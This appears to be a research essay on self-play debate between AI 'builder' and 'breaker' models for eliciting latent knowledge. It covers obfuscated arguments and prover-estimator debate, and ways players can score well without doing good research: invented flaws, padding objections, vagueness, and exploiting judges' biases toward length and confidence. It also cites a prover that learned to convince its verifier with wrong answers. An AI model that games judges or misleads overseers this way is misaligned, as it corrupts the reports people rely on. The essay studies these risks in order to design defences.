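They then ran the process in rounds, where each new program had to fight earlier winners. The new programs became steadily better against human programs they had never met, and one beat 80 per cent of them. Programs that faced up to ten earlier winners, instead of only the last one, also produced 77 per cent fewer of the circular results that a single rating can't represent.

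The 96 separate runs also drifted towards similar behaviour, although their code remained as varied as before. The drift was weak, and the researchers could detect it only by comparing many runs. Still, it shows that different-looking entries can share one underlying approach, so a tester who counts a breaker's distinct counterexamples should compare their arguments rather than their wording.

### Debate

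All these games rely on something outside the players, such as an answer key, mathematicians' scores or a simulator. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. One AI answers a question and splits its argument into smaller claims. The other picks the claim it thinks is false, and the first splits that claim further. They continue until a person can judge the remaining claim.

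*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the function step by step, the critic disputes a single step that relies on an outside library, and they end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. If each split halves the argument, 20 rounds reduce a million steps to one.

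Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with limited computing power can use debate to settle very hard problems, but their proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without that assumption, a dishonest debater can use an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, even if both know it is there. In 2020, the researcher Beth Barnes called this an obfuscated argument.

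In her example, a number several hundred digits long is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of those ten claims is false. The honest debater has to pick it, then pick the right tenth of that range, and so on. Someone guessing at random would choose correctly for five rounds in a row once in 100,000 debates. A judge who sees only the final claim will nearly always find it true and give the win to the dishonest debater.

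Such arguments also arose in experiments without anyone designing them, and an ELK builder could easily produce one by accident. For example, a builder might propose a strategy with 30 separate safeguards and a plausible argument for each. A breaker may have good general reasons to think the combination fails but be unable to name the safeguard that fails. The builder would then survive the round, because the breaker has to describe a scenario in which the strategy fails.

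### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) proposed an earlier remedy that lets the honest side win with a realistic amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which gives up much of the advantage of focusing on one claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead let the critic, called the estimator, express doubt without finding the flaw. The prover splits its argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover gains or loses according to how far off that probability turns out to be, and the estimator gets the opposite reward.

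In the example of the ten ranges, the estimator can give the number almost no chance of being prime and still give each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor, because exactly one range must contain the factor. Assume for simplicity that the judge can check the subclaim the prover picks. If the prover claims that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. A prover that can't find the factor either will be right nine times in ten, so on average it no longer gains anything from the obfuscated argument (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0).

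The same method can hurt an honest prover. Suppose the number is prime, but a dishonest estimator gives each range 90 per cent. Each figure is off by only 0.1, but together they imply that the correct conclusion is false. To limit this, the researchers require the argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because no single study matters much.

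For an honest prover with a stable argument of *d* levels, the researchers guarantee an average reward of at least 1 ÷ ρ^(*d*+1) on nearly all questions. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, so training gets a much fainter signal from delicate arguments. The result depends on several other assumptions:

- The honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim it might face.
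- Each split produces only a few subclaims, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number.
- Training reaches an equilibrium in which the estimator responds as well as it can to the prover. As Kirchner and colleagues note about their own game, nobody can guarantee this for neural networks.
- People judge the final small claims correctly.

If the argument isn't stable, an honest estimator can still stop a dishonest prover from gaining on average, but some correct arguments lose as a result. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after three of the researchers found that the main theorem was false under the original definition.

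In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She was more interested in experiments on making debate work in practice.

The stability condition is hard to meet in worst-case alignment. A builder who claims that a strategy works in every possible scenario needs every part of the argument to hold, which is the least stable kind of argument. Prover-estimator debate would tend to reject this claim even if it were true. A breaker's claim is usually shorter, and if it rests on three steps, ρ would be about 3. It may therefore be better to make the breaker the prover and the builder the estimator.

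### Does an opponent help a weaker judge?

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. According to Kirchner and colleagues' review, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates between people didn't make human judges who had limited time more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who was honest half the time. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained only to be persuasive helped both people and weaker models reach correct answers.

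These experiments mostly used questions about a short story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't, so a debater could settle many disputes with a verified quotation. An argument about a predictor that nobody has built can't be settled that way. The people who checked mathematics solutions in Kirchner's study are a closer comparison, because they could see everything and lacked only time and skill. But those problems were easy, and the training had relied on an answer key.

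UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats debate as one part of a larger plan, which also requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that training explores enough possible arguments. Irving worries about the human input in particular. Many organisations plan to use such methods to oversee automated safety research, and he remarks that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". A builder trained on the verdicts of optimistic judges would learn to propose schemes that appeal to their optimism.

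### Self-play on alignment proposals

The systems described here show what self-play can do when something checks the result. None of them applies self-play to conceptual problems, so any prediction about ELK strategies is an extrapolation.

**Shared blind spots.** When copies of one model filter proposals, the flaws that all the copies miss get through. Self-play can make this worse by training the builder to produce those flaws. Suppose 5 per cent of a builder's strategies contain a flaw that the breaker can't detect, and these always survive, while the others survive 20 per cent of the time. If each round of training makes a type of strategy more common in proportion to how often it survives, the builder's score will rise every round while the flaw spreads to 21 per cent of strategies after one round, 57 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three.

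Real training is messier, but Kirchner's results are consistent with this. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over successive rounds. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. Shao's team also noticed that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found errors.

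The last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2's training used automatic labels instead of human ones. A proof received a perfect score if repeated analyses found no valid flaw in it. The researchers found that these labels agreed well with experts' opinions. For ELK strategies, however, if every analysis missed a flaw, the flawed strategy would be labeled sound and used as a training example, and the next breaker would learn to miss the flaw too.

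Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. In the early rounds, the prover eventually learned to convince the verifier with wrong answers, and its accuracy fell below 20 per cent. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally delayed this drop in accuracy, but that required knowing which answers were wrong.

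People are vulnerable too. Clark, in *Import AI 440*, describes a study in which about 1,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4o. Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points on average when the model argued against it and rose by 13.7 when the model argued for it. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it much less persuasive when it argued for the theories, but about as persuasive as before when it argued against them. Nobody argued the other side in those conversations. A breaker might well have exposed the false claims, though claims in an ELK round are harder to look up.

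A breaker that answers every ELK strategy with the same stock counterexample, a human simulator, may win almost every round, often deservedly. The players would then stop learning. If the breaker wins 99 per cent of the time, all eight strategies in a training step will lose about 92 per cent of the time. Every reward then equals the average, so training doesn't favour any strategy over the others. With evenly matched players, all eight results would be the same in fewer than 1 per cent of steps.

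A developer could make the game more even by changing the problems or the scoring. In some problems, the developer could stipulate that training never produces a human simulator, so the breaker would have to find another failure. Others could be easy enough that a good builder sometimes wins. The builder could also earn partial credit for each known counterexample its strategy withstands.

The developer would also need to measure progress outside the game. In a zero-sum game, the two sides' rewards add up to zero whether both players are improving or both are getting worse. A builder that wins more often may have found better strategies, or its opponent may have got worse. Matches against a frozen set of older breakers would help distinguish these cases, as would tests on expert-judged strategies and counterexamples that neither player has trained on.

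## How can a player score well without doing good research?

Training rewards whatever wins rounds, including tactics that have little to do with alignment research. A person could use these tactics on purpose, and a model could learn them from the scores alone.

A breaker could use any of these shortcuts against one strategy from the ELK report. The builder trains the reporter on scenes that people can label and adds a penalty for complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that does what the reporter does. The strategy fails once the predictor is so large that honest translation needs a longer program than imitating a human, because the penalty then favors imitation. A breaker who explains this deserves the point, but a breaker can also get it in easier ways.

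### Trivial objections and false ones

Suppose the builder proposes a penalty based on program length. The breaker objects that the penalty isn't fully defined, because a program's length depends on the programming language. The builder agrees and picks a language, and nothing else changes. The objection is a nitpick, meaning that it is true but doesn't affect the proposal's main claim. A judge who checks only whether the objection is true will give the breaker a point for it.

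The breaker could also invent a flaw by claiming that the labels will be wrong because people are labelling scenes with hidden tampering. The builder said that people would not label such scenes, but a hurried judge may not go back and look. The more technical an invented flaw is, the longer it takes to check.

OpenAI ran into both problems with CriticGPT, a GPT-4-class model trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had contractors insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the code on whether they caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained nitpicks or invented bugs. OpenAI trained another model to predict the contractors' overall ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model rated highly.

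CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. But the more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a bug, and the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. The researchers could adjust this trade-off. For each piece of code, they generated 28 critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + *w* × number of comments.

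An extra comment raises the total score whenever it lowers the predicted rating by less than *w*, the bonus for each comment. As *w* increased across four settings, the average critique grew from two comments to five, and the longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more spurious claims. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best in practice. A tester who counted only real bugs would always choose the highest setting, because the spurious claims wouldn't affect the count.

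Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting. Their critiques were about as comprehensive but contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so filtering the model's claims was much of their contribution.

### False alarms in newer systems

Models from 2026 seem to make fewer false claims. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers and ran twelve AI reviewers on the altered and the clean copies. For most systems, fewer than 10 per cent of the objections to clean copies were clearly false. But across the leading systems, 30 per cent of mathematical objections to astrophysics papers and 67 per cent of those to machine learning papers were false, compared with 3 per cent of general objections, such as pointing out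 an inconsistency. These higher rates may be more relevant to ELK, where a counterexample often depends on a technical claim, such as that one program is shorter than another.

A reviewer could look accurate in these figures by hedging. A model first picked out each reviewer's clear claims and dropped the tentative ones, and objections that the judges found ambiguous didn't count as false.

A reviewer's false-positive rate, the share of its objections that are false, can rise even when the reviewer improves. With more detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 81 per cent of the planted errors in machine learning papers instead of 64 per cent, and made 9 false objections to the clean copies instead of 12. Yet its false-positive rate rose from 9 to 13 per cent, because its total number of objections fell from 131 to 69. The instructions had roughly halved the number of general remarks, which are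 rarely wrong. A breaker can lower its rate by adding such remarks. If four of its ten objections are false, adding 30 true but trivial ones lowers the rate from 40 to 10 per cent.

Readers do notice trivial remarks. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, analysed 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey of authors and reviewers. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors, but also thought they were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22). The system had checked each review for unsupported claims before sending it, but nitpicking was still one of the five most common complaints in the written comments.

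A judge can discount nitpicks by asking whether an objection would defeat the strategy, which is roughly what LMCA's centrality criterion measures. The objection about programming languages would then score almost nothing. But the judge has to decide what the strategy's main claim is, and a small flaw is sometimes fatal. Cooper and colleagues normally lower a critique's strength if a minor, obvious change to the position would avoid it. They make an exception for proposed methods, so a critique that exposes an easily patched loophole in an alignment technique still gets a high rating. This exception protects breakers who find real loopholes, but it also lets them score points for flaws the builder could quickly fix.

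A breaker can invent flaws, so someone has to check its claims. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built, checks mathematical claims with computer algebra, numerical claims by running code, and citations by reading the cited papers. Its false-positive rates were 2.8 and 4.0 per cent on the two sets of papers, and it caught 71 and 77 per cent of the planted errors. (The researchers also used its mathematics module to decide which mathematical objections were false, which may have favoured it.) In an ELK round, code can check only the parts that somebody has formalized. The rest needs a second judge, like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2 that checks whether each stated flaw is real. This second check adds work to every verdict.

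Filtering can also lose valid objections. In a test of the AAAI system on papers with planted errors, the stage that assessed significance caught 53 per cent of the errors about significance. Only 45 per cent remained in the final review, after the system had combined, criticised and revised its findings.

### Ten objections at once

A breaker can also list many objections instead of choosing one. For example, it might reply to the complexity penalty with ten objections, including that the penalty is hard to compute, that the people labelling scenes may get tired, that the predictor may change during training, and that translation might need a long program. If each objection independently has a 10 per cent chance of convincing the judge, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will.

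Tests that measure only recall encourage players to score well without doing good research, because false accusations don't lower the score. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't measure false positives, so the results don't show how many false accusations somebody would have to read to find those 93 errors.

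LMCA's criteria only partly address this tactic. Adding wrong arguments to a good critique doesn't change its ratings for centrality and strength, even if they make up 90 per cent of the text. The dead-weight criterion covers empty or irrelevant text, but not bad arguments or wordiness. The extra objections lower the ratings for correctness and for keeping to a single issue, and may lower the overall rating. However, the single-issue rating counts for very little when the LMCA team scores model judges, so a judge could ignore it.

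Allowing one objection per turn is simpler, but it makes rounds longer, and the breaker may have to choose between two real flaws. The limit should apply to arguments rather than individual claims, because the valid counterexample to the complexity penalty needs both the claim that the human simulator fits the labels and the claim that its program is shorter. Cooper and colleagues likewise count a critique as raising a single issue if it must refute several points to defeat one argument.

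### Stock counterexamples and vague ones

The breaker could respond to the complexity penalty by saying, "Training might produce a human simulator, which fits all the labels." This is true but incomplete, because the builder added the penalty to separate the two reporters. The breaker has to show that training would still favor the human simulator even when it accounts for program length as well as the labels.

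Stock objections are often a good place to start. In its contest rules, the Alignment Research Center describes a very general one, "you get what you train for". If the builder trains a model to minimise some loss, the breaker imagines a model that chooses its answers to minimise exactly that loss. The builder then has to explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the strategy would work even if it did. When the builder proposes a complexity penalty, the breaker looks for the shortest program that fits the labels, which may well be a human simulator.

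The tester can require a concrete test case to see whether the breaker has done this work. For example, the breaker might suppose that imitation takes a program of 1,000 lines and translation takes 5,000. The penalty then favours imitation, and the objection succeeds. The same objection about a human simulator would be wrong if translation took only 200 lines, because the penalty would then favour translation. However, under this requirement a breaker with a correct hunch gets no credit until it can construct a case.

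A vaguer breaker says that training might find some other short program that is dishonest in a way nobody has thought of. The builder asks what that program would do, and the breaker replies that people can't predict a system more intelligent than themselves. The builder can't refute this, and the breaker could make the same objection to any strategy.

In ARC's game, Christiano and colleagues let both players leave out details, but each must be able to give them if necessary. If nobody can make a vague counterexample precise, they take that as a sign that they have trusted their intuitions too far. In a scored test, the builder could ask for a missing detail, and the breaker would lose the point if it couldn't supply it.

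An expert judge may unknowingly fill in the detail that a vague critique leaves out. An ELK researcher who reads "the penalty might favour the wrong reporter" will think of the real counterexample, and may give the breaker credit for it. The LMCA raters found it hard to score vague critiques that pointed towards an objection they already knew was good. Models sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident, then wrote something that showed they hadn't understood it.

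The judge can guard against this by quoting the words that state each step of the argument. *TADDLE* (2026) applies a similar standard in a tool for detecting poor AI-written peer reviews. The tool has to quote a vague criticism before marking it as a defect, and it treats a criticism as unsupported if the reviewer cites a figure or formula without specific details.

Builders can abuse the right to ask for detail by asking for more after every answer. The tester could limit them to perhaps three questions per objection and require them to explain how each answer could change the verdict. A builder could then ask how many lines translation takes, but not who wrote the program.

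### The price of a rejected objection

A penalty for rejected objections discourages several of these tactics together. Suppose an upheld objection earns 1 point, a rejected one costs *c* points, and silence earns nothing. If the judge will uphold the objection with probability *p*, the expected score from making it is

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). The breaker needs more than a 50 per cent chance if *c* is 1, as in the simplest self-play rewards, and more than 75 per cent if *c* is 3.

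Suppose a breaker has thought of 100 possible objections. Twenty have a 90 per cent chance of being valid, 30 have a 60 per cent chance, and 50 have a 10 per cent chance. The breaker knows these probabilities, and the judge is always right. On average, the breaker would then make these objections:

| Cost of a rejection (*c*) | Chance needed | Objections made | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
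| 0 | above 0% | 100 | 41 | 59 |
| 0.25 | above 20% | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| 1 | above 50% | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| 3 | above 75% | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 10 | above 91% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising *c* from 0 to 0.25 removes 45 invalid objections and only 5 valid ones, but raising it from 1 to 3 removes 12 invalid objections and 18 valid ones. If *c* is 10, the breaker raises no objections, although it could have found 41 real flaws.

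The right penalty for an invalid objection, *c*, depends on who will use the objections. If a valid objection saves a research team a net ten hours after checking, and an invalid one wastes an hour, *c* should be about 0.1. The breaker should then raise any objection with more than a 9 per cent chance of being valid.

A tester who wants few false alarms could still let the breaker mark an objection as uncertain, with a reward of 0.3 if the judge upholds it and a penalty of 0.1 if not. Such an objection raises the breaker's expected score when its chance of being upheld is above 25 per cent. With *c* set at 3 for ordinary objections, the breaker would mark an objection as uncertain if that chance was between 25 and about 81 per cent. It would then go back to raising the 30 objections with a 60 per cent chance, but mark them as uncertain. The judge would have to read more, and the breaker would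 have to be good at estimating its own chances.

No value of the penalty *c* solves the problem of a fallible judge, because the breaker's score depends on whether the judge upholds an objection, not on whether it is valid. If a judge would accept an unfamiliar but valid counterexample only 40 per cent of the time, a penalty of 1 discourages the breaker from submitting it. The breaker is safer submitting a familiar objection about human simulators, or a false one that the judge finds convincing.

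### When a technical objection is good news

A breaker who submits only small technical flaws can cite Demski, who finds such objections to an informal plan encouraging. On this view, the builder learns something even from the objection about programming languages, because the breaker has not refuted the outline.

How much the builder can learn from a technical objection depends on how hard the breaker looked for deeper flaws. Suppose one outline in ten is sound, and the breaker submits a technical objection whenever it finds no deeper flaw. If the breaker finds the deeper flaw in 80 per cent of unsound outlines, a technical objection raises the chance that the outline is sound from 10 to 36 per cent. If it finds only 20 per cent of the deeper flaws, the chance rises to 12 per cent. If it never looks for them, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

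A breaker that gets the same score for every upheld objection has little reason to look for deep flaws, because the first technical flaw it finds earns just as many points. The tester can change this by asking the breaker to name the broadest version of the builder's idea that its objection defeats, and giving more points for broader versions. Breakers could then score higher by exaggerating, so the judge has to check how much of the idea the objection defeats. The tester should also measure how often the breaker finds deep flaws in strategies known to have them. Otherwise, when the breaker finds no deep flaw, nobody can tell whether it missed one or there was none to find.

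### Builders who avoid being pinned down

The builder's easiest defence is to be vague. Suppose the builder says only that training will penalise "unnatural" reporters. The breaker shows that the shortest reporter may be a human simulator, and the builder replies that "unnatural" doesn't mean long. The breaker then tries reporters that run quickly, and the builder replies that "unnatural" doesn't mean slow either. A proposal with three ambiguous terms, each with two meanings, has eight versions, and the builder can survive if the breaker misses any one of them.

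LMCA's rules make this worse if a tester copies them unchanged. When a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible interpretation under which the critique does worst. This is a sensible way to test whether a critique refutes a position, but in a game it rewards the builder for writing ambiguously. AI breakers may also be poor at noticing what a builder has left out. Seven of Litvak's 100 planted errors were missed by every system, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake.

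ARC's contest accepted broad or informal ideas from builders if they supplied one specific version that ARC could understand precisely. A test can require the same and score that version. Writing it takes the builder longer, and the details may turn out not to matter. A good idea may also lose because the builder chose a poor version of it, so the judge should record that only that version failed.

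Another builder is precise but keeps changing the proposal, so that each version answers the latest objection but fails against an earlier one. When the breaker objects that translation requires too long a program, the builder says the reporter only needs to translate the word "diamond". The breaker points out that the owner must also ask about fakes and cameras. The builder then says the reporter will translate everything, but the predictor will be small. When the breaker replies that the SmartVault needs a large predictor, the builder goes back to the one-word proposal.

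The tester can prevent this by freezing the proposal for the whole round and treating any change as a new entry. ARC's contest required entries to handle every counterexample it had already published, and a revised proposal should likewise be tested against every earlier objection. This adds work for the judge, who would have to consider 21 pairs of versions and counterexamples instead of 6 if six versions each attracted one new counterexample. Freezing also interrupts revision, an ordinary part of research that ARC's own builders often do. Builders should therefore still be able to submit better versions, as long as they can't claim that an old one survived.

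A builder can also assume away the hard part of the problem. For example, the builder might stipulate that a short program can always find the predictor's variable for the diamond. The translation is then short and the complexity penalty works, but the builder has ignored the possibility that the predictor has no such variable (an ontology mismatch).

ARC's advice to contestants suggests a remedy. Anyone proposing a penalty meant to favour the direct translator should think of a concrete case with all nine features of ARC's difficult world and check that the penalty favours honesty there. One feature is that translation can be very complex, so the builder's stipulation fails immediately. Applying this check strictly would exclude useful work, though, because a researcher may discover that a modest assumption is enough to solve the problem. A tester could therefore accept an extra assumption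 but record the result as conditional and score it separately.

### Judges who respond to style

All these remedies need a judge who responds to the breaker's argument, not its presentation. Suppose two breakers reply to the complexity penalty. One writes that translation might need a longer program than imitation if the predictor is large. The other writes three confident paragraphs claiming ARC has conclusively established that penalties have no effect on gradient descent. The second reply is false and its citation is invented, but a judge may prefer it.

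The evidence on whether model judges favour longer answers is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a negligible length bias in all 21 judges it tested, but cautions against generalising beyond its single set of conversation questions and its one way of measuring length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports a bias related to length in all five 2026 language models it tested as judges. Emotional tone and appeals to authority also affected their verdicts, although the old tendency to favour an answer because of its position had almost disappeared.

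Judge models also differ widely in how much they favour longer answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), where a positive score means that a judge prefers longer answers, Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Length can also be a legitimate clue to quality. When the longer answer was more complete, all five models in the study preferred it at least 88 per cent of the time. These figures may not carry over to ELK counterexamples, so a tester has to measure the bias on that material.

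A judge can get a good score by favoring longer answers. In LMCA, the long critiques that Cooper and colleagues wrote themselves are almost always strong, and they suspect that a model could do well on the dataset by picking up such patterns. Someone therefore needs to write long bad counterexamples and short good ones to include in a test of judges.

Confidence can be as misleading as length. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o judged claims about Covid and the climate after hearing from an AI adviser. Its accuracy fell sharply when the adviser argued confidently for the wrong answer. Its accuracy varied less when two AI debaters argued opposite sides, though it depended on who spoke first. GPT-4o is an old model, and earlier research cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found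 that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. Letting the builder answer is still an easy precaution, although it helps little against an obfuscated argument, where the builder can't find the flaw either.

Judges may also prefer their own style. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, reports that these models tended to favour answers they had written themselves. In *Judging the Judges*, however, judges didn't always prefer answers from their own model family. The human contractors in the CriticGPT study also usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did. A tester can at least keep models from judging their own counterexamples, but this may mean using a weaker judge.

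Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* also reports that language models and another kind of automated judge tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that when judges confer, a persuasive judge with a wrong opinion may win over the others, or the discussion may centre on the first argument raised. This is another reason to record each judge's verdict before any discussion.

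The danger is greater when developers use model judges to improve the breakers. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the LMCA team found model judges very helpful for developing prompts that make models write better critiques. This saves a lot of expert time, but prompts chosen this way may also lead models to write what the judges rate highly.

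A tester can measure how much presentation affects a judge by giving it the same counterexample in different styles. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a harsher test in which the wrong answers sound certain or cite invented authorities, while the right answers sound tentative or cite nobody. An ELK version could use pairs like the two replies to the complexity penalty, with experts confirming which reply is valid.

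If the judge does badly, the tester can have another model rewrite every objection in the same plain style and at about the same length before the judge sees it. The rewrites also need checking, because the model may drop a qualification that the argument depends on, or add a step that the breaker left out, in which case the breaker gets credit for the rewriter's work.
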